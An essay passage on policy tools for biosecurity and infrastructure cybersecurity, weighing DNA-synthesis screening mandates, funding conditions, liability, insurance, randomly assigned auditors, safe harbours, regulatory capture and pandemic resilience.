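The suppliers' signatures also deserve less weight, because large companies that already screen would gain from a law that raises their rivals' costs. One signer, Kevin Flyangolts, runs Aclid, a screening firm that could expect new customers. But these signers know the most about what screening costs, and they evidently don't expect the cost to ruin the industry.

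### Does the same reasoning hold for utilities?

The undercutting argument mostly fails for utilities. A household can't buy its water from the next town, so a utility that spends money on security doesn't lose customers to a rival. The weak-supplier argument applies to the power grid, where one company's failure can spread, but much less to a small water system with its own wells and tank. The remaining argument is that a failure harms outsiders, such as hospitals and neighbouring businesses.

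Money is the bigger obstacle. A security specialist at $50,000 a year costs 10 cents per resident in a city of 500,000, but about $29 per resident in a town of 1,700 such as Braham. State commissions usually let private electricity companies recover reasonable security costs from their customers, but a town council has to raise water bills itself, and voters notice the increase.

A mandate could help a water manager, who can tell the town council that the law requires the spending. But if the town doesn't have the money, a mandate may produce paperwork or divert funds from replacing old pipes. Rules for small utilities therefore make the most sense when they come with a grant or a shared regional team.

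The example of the two suppliers does fit the companies that sell equipment to utilities. A manufacturer that gives every controller its own password has to help customers who lose theirs, while a rival that uses one default password for all its controllers avoids that expense. A binding rule for manufacturers would remove the rival's advantage, and it would benefit thousands of small utilities without requiring each to employ an expert. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require secure default settings on digital products from December 2027. Equipment installed before such a rule took effect would still need to be secured.

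### Funding conditions and procurement

A funding condition changes what a supplier earns without making screening compulsory. The earnings in the two-supplier example change if 40% of orders come from federally funded buyers, who may use only a certified supplier. A supplier that skips screening while its rival screens loses all those buyers, though it still attracts 30% of the rival's other customers. It gets 780 orders and earns $15,600, slightly less than the $16,000 it would earn by screening. If the rival skips, screening pays even better, because the one certified supplier gets all 800 federally funded orders. A supplier then earns $19,520 by screening, compared with $12,000 by skipping too.

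If only 30% of orders come from federally funded buyers, a supplier earns more by doing the opposite of its rival. For example, if the rival screens, skipping screening earns $18,200 and screening earns $16,000. The market would then tend to split into one supplier that screens and serves federally funded laboratories, and another that serves everyone else without screening. NTI has much the same worry about the November 2026 policy.

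The most sensitive research is mostly federally funded. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, so a condition on federal funding would cover roughly three quarters of it. The condition would probably cover a smaller share of all DNA orders, because drug companies are among the biggest buyers. It is also unlikely to cover a malicious buyer, who would probably not seek a federal grant.

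The condition does have unusually good enforcement, because the False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. A laboratory employee who knows the university is falsely certifying its purchases therefore has a financial reason to report it, even if no inspector visits.

Procurement rules can influence AI developers, most of which don't depend on research grants. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* recommends that federal agencies require an independent test of biological capabilities for any model they buy or deploy. Companies often decide what outside testers may examine, and nothing obliges them to act on the results. A large developer might accept such a test to keep its government contracts, but a university group that gives its protein model away would not have that incentive.

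### Liability and the November recommendations

Liability needs no detailed rulebook. If companies have to pay for harm they carelessly cause, they have a reason to prevent problems that no regulator has thought of. But liability works badly for catastrophes. The $20 million supplier can't pay for a $10 billion outbreak, and its owners know this in advance. Victims would also have to trace the outbreak to one sale and persuade a court to blame the supplier as well as the attacker. The records requested in the June letter would help with the tracing.

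The administration wants to limit liability for AI. In March, a White House framework urged Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to too many lawsuits (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the autumn, the White House set up an AI task force and gave it 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. People expected the task force to limit regulation, as the title of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) indicates.

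At its November 12 meeting, Trump's AI task force discussed how to get infrastructure operators to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a CSIS newsletter, reports that the task force then recommended that federal agencies give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It also recommended clearer reporting requirements with less overlap, and more protection for infrastructure operators from punitive action by regulators. The task force reasoned that AI may have made existing cybersecurity standards outdated.

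A utility that reports an attack helps others prepare, but it also gives its regulator evidence of its own failings. Aviation has dealt with this problem since the 1970s. An American pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

The value of the task force's version depends on similar limits. If a utility reports a previously unknown flaw in its AI system, leniency does the public little harm. But if it left a default password in place for five years and then reports a break-in, a year's leniency rewards it for neglect. An agency could bar anyone from using the report as evidence while still penalising neglect that an inspector finds independently.

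Accounts also differ on who would benefit. Newsroom America describes relief for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) reports that the task force wants regulators to be lenient with AI companies whose models carry out the attacks. Leniency encourages victims to share information, but it is harder to defend for developers because they are best placed to prevent the next attack, though they too may know about incidents that nobody else has seen.

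These recommendations don't change the law by themselves. Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the US law protecting the sharing of cyber information was due to expire in December. If it lapses, companies may be more reluctant to share what they know, whatever the task force recommends.

### Insurance, private auditors and safe harbours

Insurance can make liability influence companies before an accident happens. An insurer that might have to pay for a DNA supplier's mistake has a reason to check the supplier's screening and charge more if it is careless. A careless supplier would then pay more every year, not only after a disaster. Cyber insurers already ask many customers about their login security and backups.

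But insurers need data on past losses to set a price, and there have been no attacks with synthetic DNA. They also avoid risks that could hit many customers at once. Lloyd's of London told its insurers in 2022 to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, and insurers might see a flaw in an AI model that hundreds of utilities use as a similar risk. Nuclear power offers one precedent, since US law requires plant operators to carry private insurance and to share the cost of a larger accident, up to a cap. But a statute created that system, so insurance on this scale may be more of an addition to binding rules than an alternative.

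The Belfer Center proposes a market of licensed private auditors for frontier AI models. The government would define the safety outcomes, NIST or its AI testing unit would supply technical standards, and the auditors would enforce the safeguards. This could bring in technical staff faster than government hiring does. It also addresses the center's complaint that company frameworks lack common standards and can weaken under competitive pressure.

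An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, the regulator assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

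An AI model is harder to audit than a chimney's emissions because there is no single number to measure. Still, governments could easily copy the practice of assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally. A government that licenses auditors but lets each AI company choose its own would lose much of the benefit.

A safe harbour gives a company legal protection if it follows a recognised standard. The standard stays voluntary, but companies have more reason to follow it. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme follows a framework such as NIST's. SecureBio suggests liability protection for AI developers that submit their models to independent testing and deal with the risks found. Without that protection, a company may avoid testing because a bad result could be used against it in court.

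A safe harbour works only as well as the standard it relies on. A broad one would stop courts from finding common practice too careless, as a court did in the 1932 tugboat case, and companies would have little legal reason to do more than the standard requires. Protecting developers who fix "identified" risks could also reward them for choosing superficial tests. These problems are smaller if a company must meet the latest version of the standard to keep its protection, and if someone outside the company decides what to test.

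### Who would end up writing the rules?

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates more than the public. Both sectors face this risk because the agencies need the industry's expertise and often can't match its salaries. Hopkins worries that screening rules would favor large DNA suppliers over smaller ones, because large suppliers can comply more easily. A large supplier could argue for expensive paperwork that does little to catch dangerous orders but keeps new companies out.

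Hopkins's remedy is more competition among screening firms, clear and public NIST standards, and tax incentives and export support for American screening companies. The incentives and export support could lower costs for small suppliers, but they would also create an industry whose income depends on the mandate. Its companies would have a reason to oppose relaxing the rules later, even if evidence showed that some checks were useless.

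Capture can also make rules too weak. A company may support a modest federal law mainly because it replaces stricter state laws, or support a safe harbour whose conditions it already meets. The changes a proposed rule would require of its supporters are therefore more informative than the number of supporters.

Voluntary standards don't avoid this problem, since the companies usually write them. James Diggans, who chairs the gene synthesis consortium's board, is also a vice-president of Twist Bioscience. That isn't improper for an industry body, but customers and the public have no vote there. A public agency at least has to publish most of its binding rules in draft and answer comments. Agencies could reduce the risk further by publishing the results of blind tests of screening systems, as long as they don't reveal which sequences get through. The results would show whether a rule catches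 dangerous orders.

### The case for resilience

Some of the money and effort could go into limiting the damage when prevention fails. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends that companies keep strengthening the safeguards on their models, but finds that even strong safeguards are not sufficient, partly because no company can control open models. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) puts detection, attribution and response alongside prevention. An attacker who expects a country to spot an outbreak early and contain it has less reason to start one. That may influence a hostile government more than a lone attacker who would be satisfied with any amount of harm.

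Preparation also works against natural outbreaks. Suppose a country faces a 1% chance of a natural pandemic each year and a 0.1% chance of a deliberate one, and either would cost $1 trillion. Screening that prevents half of the deliberate pandemics would save an average of $500 million a year. Vaccines and hospital preparations that cut the damage of any pandemic by just 5% would save $550 million. These figures are invented, but they show how a modest improvement in preparedness can be worth as much as a very effective safeguard. If each costs much less than it saves, a government should pay for both.

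The same goes for backup tanks and manual controls at a water utility, and nobody has to settle how much AI adds to the risk before paying for them.

But governments still have to choose between voluntary and binding measures for resilience. A hospital that keeps spare beds for a pandemic pays for them every year, while much of the benefit goes to people who may never be its patients. A power company's spare transformers likewise protect businesses that pay nothing extra for them. Hospitals and power companies will probably invest too little in resilience on their own, so a government that wants more has to pay for it or require it.
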